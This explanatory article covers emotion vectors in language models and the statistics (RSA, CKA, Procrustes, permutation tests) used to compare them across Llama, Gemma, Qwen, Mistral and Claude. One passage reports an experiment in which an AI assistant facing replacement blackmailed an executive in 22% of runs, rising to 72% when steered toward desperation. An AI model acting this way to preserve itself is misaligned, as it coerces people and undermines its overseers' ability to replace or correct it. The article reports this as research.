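# Similarity of emotion representations across language model families

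## What are emotion vectors, and why compare them between models?

An emotion vector is a direction in the internal activity of a language model that separates text about one emotion, such as fear, from text about other emotions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next piece of text in very large collections of human writing. Much of that writing is about people who are angry, ashamed or in love. What people say or do next often depends on how they feel, so information about feelings helps a model predict the text.

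The AI company Anthropic published the most detailed study of these directions, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in April 2026. The researchers extracted 171 emotion vectors from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found them arranged much as people arrange emotions when they rate emotion words. Other researchers then looked for the same arrangement in models that anyone can download, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen.

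### How a concept can be a direction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table supplies a fixed list of numbers for each token. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here. Each layer computes an update from the current lists and adds it to them. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "shaking" can differ between a story about terror and one about a paint tin. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every possible next token.

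Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the "residual stream". At any depth, it is the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This total is a list of numbers whose length varies by model. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, worked with lists of 1,152 numbers per token in Google's Gemma-3 1B and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (the "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts).

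A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Subtracting the average residual stream over many passages of other kinds from the average over many frightening passages gives an arrow from "other" towards "frightening". A new passage's score is the dot product of its list and the arrow, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If the model represents fear along roughly that line, frightening text scores higher. The pattern across all the numbers represents fear, so no single number has to. The angle between two such arrows measures how alike they are, usually through its cosine, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposites.

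### The recipe Anthropic used on Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 everyday topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice or a neighbour wanting to install a fence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each emotion on each topic, 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensation, dialogue or circumstance. Otherwise, the vectors might have reflected little more than the presence of a word. In one "nervous" story, a student paces outside a coach's office, wiping sweaty palms. As a check, the researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions.

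They then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. Within each story they averaged over tokens from the 50th onwards, because the first sentences may not yet reveal the emotion. Averaging again over all the stories for an emotion *e* gives one mean vector, *m*(*e*). The emotion vector is that mean minus the mean over all the emotions:

*v*(*e*) = *m*(*e*) − average of *m* over all 171 emotions

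The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as English narrative prose and Claude's habits of style, and leaves what sets the fear stories apart from the rest. Every vector is therefore relative to the list of words. "Fear" here means fear compared with the average of these 171 words, and a different list would shift all the vectors together.

Some of what remained had nothing to do with emotion. To remove it, the researchers generated emotionless dialogues (factual questions, code, practical advice), recorded the model's activations on them, and applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept enough of the leading directions to account for half the variance in the neutral activations, then subtracted the part of each emotion vector that lay along them, reasoning that variation in emotionless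 text cannot be emotional. For a neutral direction *u* of length 1, this replaces an emotion vector *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u*)*u*. The cleanup made readings steadier from token to token, but the main findings also hold without it. Most of the reported results come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Emotion vectors respond to the meaning of a text as well as its vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, and varied only the dose. As it rose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers. Adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, which researchers call steering, also changed the model's stated preferences and behavior. In one test, an AI assistant about to be replaced had the opportunity to blackmail an executive. An early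 version of the model chose blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, 72% when the researchers added the "desperate" vector, and none when they added the same amount of "calm".

Sofroniew and colleagues call this pattern "functional emotions" and take no position on whether the model feels anything.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists have long described emotions using a few dimensions, such as valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated it is, from sleepy to alert). In 1980 the American psychologist James Russell set out the best-known scheme, the circumplex model, which arranges feelings around a circle with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. Russell placed 28 states on this plane, according to *Effects of affective priming through music on the use of emotion words*. *The Confrustion Constellation*, a paper on confusion and frustration, gives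 a typical feeling for each quarter of the circle: happy (pleasant, activated), anxious (unpleasant, activated), sad (unpleasant, deactivated) and content (pleasant, deactivated). Within each quarter, neighbouring emotions shade into each other.

Claude's emotion vectors have a similar structure. Fear lies close to anxiety and sadness close to grief, while joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the 171 vectors into ten clusters and got recognisable families, including 20 words for exuberant joy, 25 for hostile anger and 41 for fear and overwhelm.

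They then applied principal component analysis to the emotion vectors. The first axis runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. In 1977, Russell and Albert Mehrabian published human ratings of pleasure and arousal for 45 of these emotions. Positions on the first axis correlated with the pleasure ratings at *r* = 0.81, and positions on the second with the arousal ratings at *r* = 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match.

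The valence and arousal axes explain about 26% and 15% of the variance among the vectors, according to the caption in Anthropic's study. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) points out that the axis labels in the same study give 27% and 14%. Either way, about 59% of the variance lies outside these two axes. Two models could therefore match on valence and arousal and still differ in most of the detail, such as where guilt lies relative to shame. The arousal axis is also less clearly defined than the valence axis, since it falls on a mixture of the second and third components, depending on the layer.

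Sofroniew and colleagues treat the match with human ratings as a sanity check and write that they "do not regard these findings as particularly surprising". They expect that a much simpler text-embedding model, given the same stories or even just the emotion words, might produce something similar. This matters when comparing models, because if human language arranges emotion words by pleasantness so consistently that almost any statistical model learns the pattern, two large models can share a valence axis without having much else in common.

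### What a study of one model leaves open

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on the same model. The company published its prompts and topics but, as Hollowell notes, not the stories or the model's number of layers. Claude both wrote the stories and supplied the activations, so the vectors show how Claude represents emotions as Claude portrays them.

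The arrangement could have several sources, including Anthropic's own training. Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, the model learns only to predict text, which produces a base model. In the second, called post-training, the developer trains it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Anthropic shapes the assistant character called Claude in this second stage, and may shape its emotional vocabulary too.

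Sofroniew and colleagues think most of this arrangement existed before post-training. They applied the same vectors to Claude's base model, and the readings correlated with the finished model's at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training mainly shifted which emotions were active, towards "brooding" and "reflective" and away from "playful" and "exuberant". This evidence is only suggestive, because they assumed each vector meant the same thing in both models and did not extract a new set from the base model. If they are right, the arrangement comes from human text, which other companies also use heavily in training. Hollowell reports that the researchers expect the broad findings to carry over to other models and the details to vary.

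A model family is a set of models that share a developer, a name and usually a design and training lineage. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models of the same name. Many of these developers release both a base model and an instruction-tuned one, which lets researchers separate the effect of family from the effect of assistant training. Jeong compared six such pairs. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) looked for Claude's pattern in two open models, and Hollowell repeated Anthropic's procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B.

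Jeong gives a practical reason for the comparison, which is that if emotion vectors generalise across models, there is some basis for using safety tools developed on one model on another. If they don't, people need to know before they try. There is also a scientific question of whether predicting text leads models to this arrangement of emotion vectors regardless of who trains them. If it does, that would be a small piece of evidence for the convergence hypothesis, the idea that models come to represent the world alike as they improve.

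### Why the numbers do not line up

The "fear" vectors from Llama and Gemma often can't be compared number by number, because one may have 4,096 entries and the other 1,152. Even when the lengths agree, we learn almost nothing from a match or mismatch, because the 17th number in one model has no particular relation to the 17th number in another.

Two models can give identical answers to every question and still hold completely different numbers inside. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observed that one could rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to compensate, without changing the model's behaviour. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, uses this property. The normalisation step in these models divides each vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change, so a rotation at one point can be cancelled exactly at the next. *ARO* (2026),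 a paper on training methods, explains that the same rotation has to apply throughout the model, from the embedding table to the output.

For example, a model with two dimensions might have joy at (1, 0) and fear at (−0.8, 0.6). Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives a second model with joy at (0, 1) and fear at (−0.6, −0.8). The cosine between the two joy vectors is 0, as if they were unrelated. But the cosine between joy and fear is −0.8 in both models, because rotation preserves the angles between vectors.

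Real models depart slightly from this ideal. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that individual coordinates in trained models are not wholly arbitrary, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters. But even if a coordinate has a special role in one model, that is no reason to expect the same coordinate to have the same role in a separately trained one.

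### Three different things "the same" could mean

Researchers who say that two models represent emotions similarly may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the *relations* among emotions are the same. If fear is close to anxiety and far from calm in one model, it is in the other too, and the same holds for every other pair. Checking this takes only a table of similarities from each model, with no translation between them. The claim can be true whatever directions the vectors themselves point in. In Claude, for example, Sofroniew and colleagues extracted one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking in a dialogue and another for the emotion of the other party. The two sets are nearly at right angles to each other, yet their tables of similarities among the 171 emotions are very similar.

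A stronger claim is that the vectors *correspond after a mapping*. To test this, researchers fit a mathematical translation from one model's space to the other's and check whether it maps the first model's fear vector onto the second model's. How much this proves depends on the data used to fit the mapping. If all the lengths and angles within two sets of vectors agreed exactly, some rotation would align the sets perfectly, so success on the emotions used in the fit adds little to the first claim. A more informative test uses an emotion left out of the fit, or a mapping fitted on text with no emotional labels. Representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment and Procrustes alignment, the standard methods in this area, differ partly in which of these two claims they can support.

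The strongest claim is that a fear vector from one model, once translated, makes the other model act more fearfully. A good match in the second sense does not guarantee this. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different families. In each model, the direction that best detected the concept was different from the one that best changed the output. A vector can detect fear well by picking up something that merely accompanies it in the text, even if the later layers make little use of that signal. Whether a translated vector changes behaviour depends on how those layers use it, which a table of similarities does not show.

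## How can emotion spaces with different coordinates be compared?

The coordinates of two models are unrelated, so a comparison has to use something that doesn't depend on them. Researchers mostly use three methods. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare how emotions relate to each other in one model with how they relate in the other. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best matches one model's vectors to the other's. The three methods agree on easy cases but can disagree a lot on harder ones.

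Four emotions in a plane are enough to show how each method works. Suppose model A has these vectors, with valence as the first number and arousal as the second:

- joy (2, 1)
- calm (2, −1)
- fear (−2, 1.5)
- sadness (−2, −1.5)

Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, which puts joy at (−1, 2), calm at (1, 2), fear at (−1.5, −2) and sadness at (1.5, −2). As in the earlier two-emotion example, the native cosine (the cosine between two models' vectors for the same emotion before any alignment) is 0 for every emotion, even though the emotions are arranged identically relative to each other in both models.

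### RSA: comparing two tables of distances

RSA comes from neuroscience. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because nobody could say which measurement point in a brain scan corresponded to which unit in a computer model. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains or two language models. RSA compares the distances between activity patterns rather than the patterns themselves.

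For emotion vectors, the method has three steps:

1. In each model, compute the distance between every pair of emotion vectors and enter it in a table, the dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
2. Keep only the entries above the diagonal, since the table is symmetric and each emotion is at distance 0 from itself. With *n* emotions this leaves *n*(*n* − 1)/2 numbers, which is 6 for four emotions and 210 for 21.
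3. Correlate the two lists of numbers.

As a formula, with *D*ᴬ and *D*ᴮ for the two tables:

RSA(A, B) = correlation of *D*ᴬ(*i*, *j*) with *D*ᴮ(*i*, *j*) over all pairs *i* < *j*

Steps 1 and 3 each involve a choice. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations, because distances in one system usually can't be expected to be proportional to distances in the other. Spearman's correlation, the usual choice, replaces each distance with its rank before correlating. For the distance, Jeong used cosines between the emotion vectors, and plain (Euclidean) distance is also common. Some studies use 1 minus the Pearson correlation across coordinates. This can change a little under rotation, because it subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates, which depends on where the axes point.

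In model A, joy is 2 from calm, and fear is 3 from sadness. The joy–fear and calm–sadness distances are both 4.03, and the joy–sadness and calm–fear distances are both 4.72. Rotating the plane doesn't change these distances, so model B has the same distance table and the RSA score is 1.

### CKA: comparing two tables of inner products

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. It uses inner products (dot products) where RSA uses distances. Let *X* be a table with one row per emotion and one column per coordinate of model A, with the average of each column subtracted, and let *Y* be the same for model B. The table of all inner products between emotions, called the Gram matrix, is *K* = *XX*ᵀ for A and *L* = *YY*ᵀ for B. Then:

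CKA = Σ *K*(*i*, *j*) *L*(*i*, *j*) / √( Σ *K*(*i*, *j*)² × Σ *L*(*i*, *j*)² )

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, treating each matrix as one long vector. CKA is easier to compute by hand from the columns, as ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, *X*ᵀ*X* has 16 for valence, 6.5 for arousal and zeros elsewhere. Turning the plane only rearranges these numbers, so CKA is (16² + 6.5²)/(16² + 6.5²) = 1.

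CKA stays the same if one rotates or reflects either model's vectors or multiplies them all by one factor, but it changes if one stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues intended this. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same score to any two sets of vectors when there are at least as many coordinates as examples. Emotion studies easily meet this condition, with 21 or 171 emotions and often thousands of coordinates. An unrestricted linear map can carry almost any 21 vectors exactly onto any other 21, so the existence of such a map isn't evidence that two models represent emotions similarly.

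They also trained ten image-recognition networks with the same design from different random starting points and tested whether each method matched a layer to its counterpart in another network. The most similar layer was the counterpart 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 15.1% with the best variant of canonical correlation analysis, the main method until then.

### Procrustes: fitting a rotation

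Orthogonal Procrustes analysis aligns one space with another using only rotations and reflections. It finds the matrix *Q* that minimizes ‖*X* − *YQ*‖, with the constraint that *QQ*ᵀ is the identity matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. Peter Schönemann published a general solution in 1966. One computes *Y*ᵀ*X*, uses singular value decomposition to split it into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ (a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation), and drops the stretches to get *Q* = *UV*ᵀ.

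A common score is the disparity, the share of squared length still unexplained after the best rotation and one overall rescaling:

disparity = 1 − (sum of the stretches in Σ)² / (‖*X*‖² ‖*Y*‖²)

A perfect fit gives a disparity of 0, as in the example, where *Q* turns B back by 90 degrees. If the models have different widths, one can pad the shorter vectors with zeros.

One advantage of Procrustes over RSA and CKA is that it produces a map, *Q*, from one space to the other. Applying *Q* to a vector that was not used in the fit gives that vector's predicted position in the other space.

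### What happens when the models disagree

If we swap fear and sadness in model B, both models still represent joy and calm as pleasant and fear and sadness as unpleasant. But model B now represents sadness as agitated and fear as listless.

| Measure | Does not change under | B is A turned by 90° | Fear and sadness also swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Spearman, Euclidean distance) | rotation, reflection, rescaling, anything else that keeps the order of the distances | 1 | 0.52 |
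| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, rescaling | 1 | 0.88 |
| Procrustes disparity (0 is perfect) | rotation, reflection, rescaling | 0 | 0.32 |

In RSA, the swap exchanges the two distances of 4.03 with the two of 4.72 and leaves the two short distances unchanged. The ranks in A are 1, 2, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5 (ties share a rank), and correlating them with the rearranged ranks gives 8.5/16.5, or 0.52. Cosine distances have the same order, so they also give 0.52. The Pearson correlation of the raw Euclidean distances is higher, at 0.83, because the exchanged distances differ from each other much less than they differ from the two short ones.

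The arousal columns are now (1, −1, 1.5, −1.5) in A and, after undoing the rotation, (1, −1, −1.5, 1.5) in B. Their inner product falls from 6.5 to −2.5, so CKA becomes (16² + 2.5²)/(16² + 6.5²) = 262.25/298.25 ≈ 0.88.

For Procrustes, the stretches are 16 and 2.5, and the total squared length of each set is 22.5, so the disparity is 1 − (18.5/22.5)² = 0.32. The best map is a reflection that flips the arousal axis, so that fear and sadness fit exactly but joy and calm swap places. With rotations only, the disparity would be 0.64. In a real model, allowing only rotations makes no difference, because a flat figure can be turned over through a spare dimension.

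The two models have a CKA of 0.88 even though their arousal coordinates correlate at −0.38 across the four emotions. In Kornblith and colleagues' formulas, CKA compares each main axis of one model with each main axis of the other and weights each comparison by the product of the variances along the two axes. Valence accounts for 71% of the variance in the example but 86% of the sum of squares that determines the score. CKA would still be 0.86 if B's arousal coordinates had the same spread but no correlation with A's. CKA also squares each comparison, so a reversed arousal axis adds as much to the score as a matching one.

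Valence is less dominant in real models. In Claude, the first two axes, valence and arousal, explain about 26% and 15% of the variance, so valence would count about three times as much as arousal in CKA (26² against 15²). Two models could still look very similar under CKA even if they matched only on valence.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, built a similar case for RSA, with 20 points in five classes. When they shuffled the members within each class but left the classes in place, RSA was 0.93 over all pairs and −0.16 over nearest neighbours only. When they kept the classes intact but rearranged their centres, it was 0.14 over all pairs and 1 over nearest neighbours. They propose a version of RSA that gives nearby pairs more weight, computed at several settings. For emotions, this would test the easy question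 of whether fear is far from joy separately from the harder question of whether guilt is closer to shame than to sadness.

None of these scores can detect when one emotion space is a mirror image of the other. If B swaps joy with calm as well as fear with sadness, every distance in the table stays the same, so all three methods give a perfect score even though B's arousal is reversed relative to A's. An exact mirror image is unlikely with 21 emotions, but the possibility shows that relations alone don't establish that two vectors represent the same emotion.

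### Few emotions, thousands of dimensions

A high CKA can also come from unrelated vectors. If *n* vectors each have *p* coordinates drawn independently at random with mean 0 and variance 1, the inner product of a vector with itself is a sum of *p* squares, so it is close to *p*. The inner product of two different vectors is a sum of *p* terms that mostly cancel, so its size is on the order of √*p*. With 4,096 coordinates, the diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are about 4,096, and the other entries are typically about 64 in size, either positive or negative.

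The Gram matrix is therefore nearly *p* times the identity matrix. A second set of random vectors, unrelated to the first, gives nearly the same matrix up to scale, and centring changes both in the same way, so CKA, which compares the two matrices, is near 1.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the ordinary CKA score for random data. When both sets have *p* coordinates and *n* items, the approximation is *p*/(*p* + *n* + 1). With 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.995 for 21 emotions and 0.96 for 171. Murphy and colleagues found the same effect in real data when they compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the pictures were correctly paired than when the pairing was shuffled.

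Real emotion vectors concentrate on a few axes, which lowers the score expected by chance. For a given pair of models, this chance score is the average CKA over every way of reassigning the emotion labels in one model, and it equals √(*r*ᴬ*r*ᴮ)/(*n* − 1). Here *r* is each model's effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along its main axes. In the four-emotion example *r* is 1.70, so the 0.88 after the swap should be compared with a chance score of 0.57, not 0.

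The debiased estimator removes this baseline. It replaces the diagonal of each Gram matrix with zeros, since that is where the spurious agreement sits, and then centres the remaining entries *a*(*i*, *j*) with adjusted denominators:

*ã*(*i*, *j*) = *a*(*i*, *j*) − (sum of row *i*)/(*n* − 2) − (sum of column *j*)/(*n* − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))

The diagonal stays at zero. The debiased score is the cosine between the two adjusted matrices. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages 0 over random relabellings. In the example with the swap, the score is 0.72. Murphy and colleagues found that it stayed at about zero for random matrices and shuffled brain data.

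RSA avoids this problem because it leaves out the diagonal and the correlation subtracts the average distance. Procrustes is still affected, because a handful of random vectors in thousands of dimensions all have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to each other, so a rotation can fit one such set to any other almost perfectly.

### Testing against chance

With 21 emotions, RSA correlates 210 pairs of distances. These pairs aren't independent, because the distances in each model all come from the same 21 vectors. If one model's "brooding" vector is inaccurate, 20 of its distances are affected. The standard formula for a *p*-value requires independent observations, so Jeong declines to give one. However, a plot title in the same paper includes a *p*-value of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹ for a single pair of models, roughly what the formula gives for 210 independent observations.

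The usual alternative is a permutation test. One shuffles the emotion labels of one model, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. If *K* is the number of shuffles, then:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (*K* + 1)

The shuffle has to move whole emotions, keeping each one's row and column together, which statisticians call a Mantel test. Luke Chang warns in course notes that shuffling individual entries can give over-optimistic *p*-values, but also finds the Mantel test too conservative for small samples. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) note that distance estimates depend on each other and differ in how noisy they are, and that RSA needs to account for both to have close to the best possible chance of detecting a real difference.

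A permutation test needs enough emotions to shuffle. Four emotions allow 24 orderings, and in the example two of them, the correct one and its mirror image, give a perfect RSA. The smallest possible *p*-value is then 2/24, or about 0.08, so even an exact copy would fail the conventional 0.05 threshold. Nili and colleagues set the minimum at seven items, but their software requires 20 because nobody had validated the test on very small sets. Jeong's 21 emotions just meet that requirement, but *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses only six.

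However, passing the test rules out only the hypothesis that the two tables are unrelated, and two models that share only a valence axis will usually pass. A small *p*-value indicates some agreement, but we have to judge how much from the size of the score.

The result also applies only to the emotions on the list. Similarly, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that a CKA score on a finite set of items is generally valid only for those items. To draw conclusions about emotions in general, one can resample the list at random with replacement and see how much the score changes. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a bootstrap that resamples subjects and stimuli at the same time, which here would be models and emotions.

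Searching over layers can also produce a high score by luck. Two models with 28 and 32 layers offer 896 pairs of layers, and the best of 896 scores will be high even when nothing matches. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this inflation can grow with the number of pairs, so deeper models can seem more alike because they have more layers. Their correction repeats the entire search on every shuffled copy of the data and rescales the score so that zero marks the high end of the shuffled scores. Jeong mostly avoids the problem by choosing the layer where each model's emotion vectors are furthest apart, without using the other model.

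Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute this correction. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, they argue that correcting a maximum over layers can erase a real trend, because the chance level rises with a model's effective number of dimensions. For one group of Llama models, the correction changed the trend between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the features of individual models. When they corrected the score at a fixed depth, the trend with language-model size kept its sign. Choosing the layer in advance, by a rule that doesn't involve the other model, avoids this dispute.

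Shi and colleagues also rank these measures by how much a perfect score implies. A CKA of 1 means that all squared distances agree up to one scale factor, which guarantees a perfect rank correlation. The reverse isn't true, because changing the distances while keeping their order can lower CKA without affecting Spearman's correlation. CKA is therefore the stricter test for exact agreement, but at 0.88 it can be the more lenient one, as the swap showed.

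### How high could the score be?

Even two identical models would score slightly below 1 if researchers used different stories for each, because they estimate each emotion vector from a limited number of stories. If one model's tables from two sets of stories correlate at only 0.85, a correlation of 0.80 with another model is close to the highest we could expect. If the two tables correlate at 0.99, the same 0.80 points to a real difference between the models.

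Neuroscientists call this limit the noise ceiling. Nili and colleagues estimate it from a group of people who saw the same stimuli. Correlating each person's table with the group average gives an upper bound, because the average includes that person, and correlating each person's table with the average of everyone else gives a lower bound. For a pair of language models, one can estimate each model's reliability by splitting the stories in half, building a table from each half, and correlating the two tables. The highest correlation to expect between the two models' tables, when each is built from half the stories, is about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, by a classical result in statistics. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, it is about 0.85.

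Noise also inflates distances. Two emotions with identical true vectors will appear some distance apart, because errors add to a squared distance whichever way they point. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) lists cross-validated distances among the methods now standard in neuroscience. To calculate the cross-validated distance between fear and anxiety, researchers compute the difference between their vectors separately in each half of the data, then take the dot product of the two differences. Errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

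### Anisotropy, and a correction that cannot work

In some models, the residual stream points in nearly the same direction regardless of the text. Researchers call this anisotropy and measure it by the average cosine similarity between activations. Jeong used 20 neutral sentences such as "Today is Tuesday." and got values from 0.491 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to 0.997 for the base version of Gemma-3 1B.

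That Gemma model's emotion table correlated at only about 0.2 with the tables of all eleven other models, including its instruction-tuned version. Jeong interprets this as a measurement failure, because a model with a distinct but well-defined arrangement of emotions would probably resemble some models more than others. Jeong recommends reporting anisotropy beside every score and treating scores as unreliable when either model's anisotropy is above about 0.95.

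Anisotropic activations share a large component that cancels when one subtracts the average over emotions, but the differences that remain can be small enough to be lost to rounding. Jeong stored activations as 16-bit numbers, which hold about three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024, these numbers are spaced half a unit apart, so a difference of 0.2 between fear and calm can be rounded away. In the Gemma base model, the arithmetic failed completely from around layer 12. Jeong took the vectors from layer 9, where the numbers were still well defined, but says the paper can't fully separate the effects of rounding from a real property of the model. The instruction-tuned Gemma, with an anisotropy of 0.982, is also above the 0.95 threshold, yet its table correlates at 0.53 to 0.63 with those of the five other families. The threshold is based on two versions of one small model, so it is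 better used as a warning than as a cutoff.

Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by rescaling each table:

corrected table = (table − (1 − anisotropy)) / (standard deviation of the table)

Subtracting a constant from every distance and dividing by a positive number does not change the result. The distances keep their order, so Spearman's correlation stays the same. Pearson's correlation also stays the same, because the divisor appears in both the top and the bottom of its formula and cancels. In the four-emotion example, multiplying the distances 2, 3, 4.03 and 4.72 by 10, or subtracting 1 from each, leaves RSA after the swap at 0.52. The same is true of any correction that applies one straight-line formula to a whole table. A correction that could change the result has to act earlier, for example by removing the dominant directions from the vectors before computing cosines. Jeong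 mentions this option but did not try it.

### Predicting an emotion left out of the fit

With few emotions, a rotation can closely align almost any two sets of emotion vectors. A better test is to fit the rotation on all the emotions but one, apply it to the held-out emotion, and measure the cosine between the predicted vector and the real one. The test is repeated for each emotion, and the cosines are averaged.

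The four-emotion example shows how much stricter this test is. When B is A rotated by 90 degrees, a rotation fitted on any three emotions predicts the fourth exactly. After the swap, the best fit to all four emotions still has an average cosine of 0.80. But a map fitted on joy, calm and fear puts sadness at (−1.10, 2.25) instead of (−2, −1.5), a cosine of −0.19. The cosine is also −0.19 when fear is left out, and 0.38 when either joy or calm is, so the average held-out cosine is 0.10.

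Xing and colleagues used this test on models that process both images and text. They fitted the rotation on five emotions, predicted the sixth, and compared the score with those from shuffled labels. They counted a score as a success if it was more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. Random vectors of the same length gave held-out cosines near zero, as expected of a sound test.

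Centring the vectors on the average of all six emotions is an easy mistake that spoils the test. The vectors then add up to zero, so the sixth is exactly minus the sum of the other five. A rotation that fits the five automatically predicts the sixth, and even unrelated random vectors would score close to 1. Leaving the held-out emotion out of the average prevents this. Otherwise, the shuffled data at least needs the same centring, so that the baseline rises too.

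Held-out cosines tend to be lower than the other scores, largely because the rotation is fitted on so few emotions. Five vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions determine the rotation only within the directions they span. If disgust is the held-out emotion and part of it can't be expressed as a mixture of anger, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, the fit can't determine where that part should go. Two models with exactly the same emotion geometry could therefore score well below 1. This means a held-out cosine of 0.3 isn't comparable to an RSA of 0.3, and is better judged against the shuffled baseline. Fitting on more emotions reduces the problem, as does fitting the map on a large body of ordinary text or images, which covers many more directions.

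## How similar is emotion geometry in Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and other families?

Emotion geometry looks fairly similar across families, judging by the few models compared directly. Jeong measured 21 emotions in small open-weight models. Among the five main instruction-tuned models, RSA scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.83. Most other studies compare each model with human ratings of emotion words. These studies add several larger models but are weaker evidence that the models resemble each other.

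### A direct comparison of five models

Jeong tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models: Google's Gemma-3 1B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Hugging Face's SmolLM2 1.7B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral 7B. Jeong counts these as six families, although two are Llama models. Gemma-3 1B matched the others less well, probably because of its extreme anisotropy, and Jeong left it out of the main comparison.

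The list had 20 emotions, such as "afraid", "grateful", "guilty" and "hostile", plus "neutral". For each one, Jeong ran short third-person passages through every model and recorded the residual stream at the last token, whereas Anthropic averaged over most of each story. Jeong then averaged over each emotion's passages and subtracted the mean over all 21 categories to get the emotion vectors. It isn't clear how many passages each emotion had. The methods section mentions several, but an appendix mentions "21 emotion-labeled passages", which would be one each. If there was only one, the "guilty" vector mixes guilt with whatever else that passage was about.

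Jeong chooses the layer where the average cosine between the 21 vectors is lowest. This rule is less informative than it sounds, because the vectors add up to zero. Their average cosine therefore reaches its minimum of −1/20 at any layer where they all have the same length, however tightly some emotions cluster. In the five main models, the chosen layers were between 38% and 54% of the way through.

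Across the ten pairs formed by the five models, scores ranged from 0.742, between Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, to 0.919, between the two Llamas. The mean is 0.82 for the nine pairs other than the Llama pair, which compares models within one family.

Removing the Llama pair also removes a small apparent effect of size. Jeong reports a mean of 0.825 for the three pairs of models under 4 billion parameters, and 0.838 for the seven pairs that include Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. Without the Llama pair, the second mean is also 0.825. Among models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the bigger ones from different families were therefore no more alike than the smaller ones. The base versions of the five models gave a similar range and mean, so the agreement doesn't depend on assistant training.

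### Is 0.83 as high as it could be?

Jeong describes these correlations as "unusually high even for repeated runs of the same model", but the study didn't measure this noise ceiling. Whether the claim is plausible depends on what counts as a repeated run.

If it means repeating the measurement, the claim is wrong. The passages are fixed and the procedure involves no random sampling, so a second run should give almost exactly the same table. Jeong came close to testing this by extracting the vectors of Llama 3.2 3B with two software libraries, and the two tables correlated at 0.99999.

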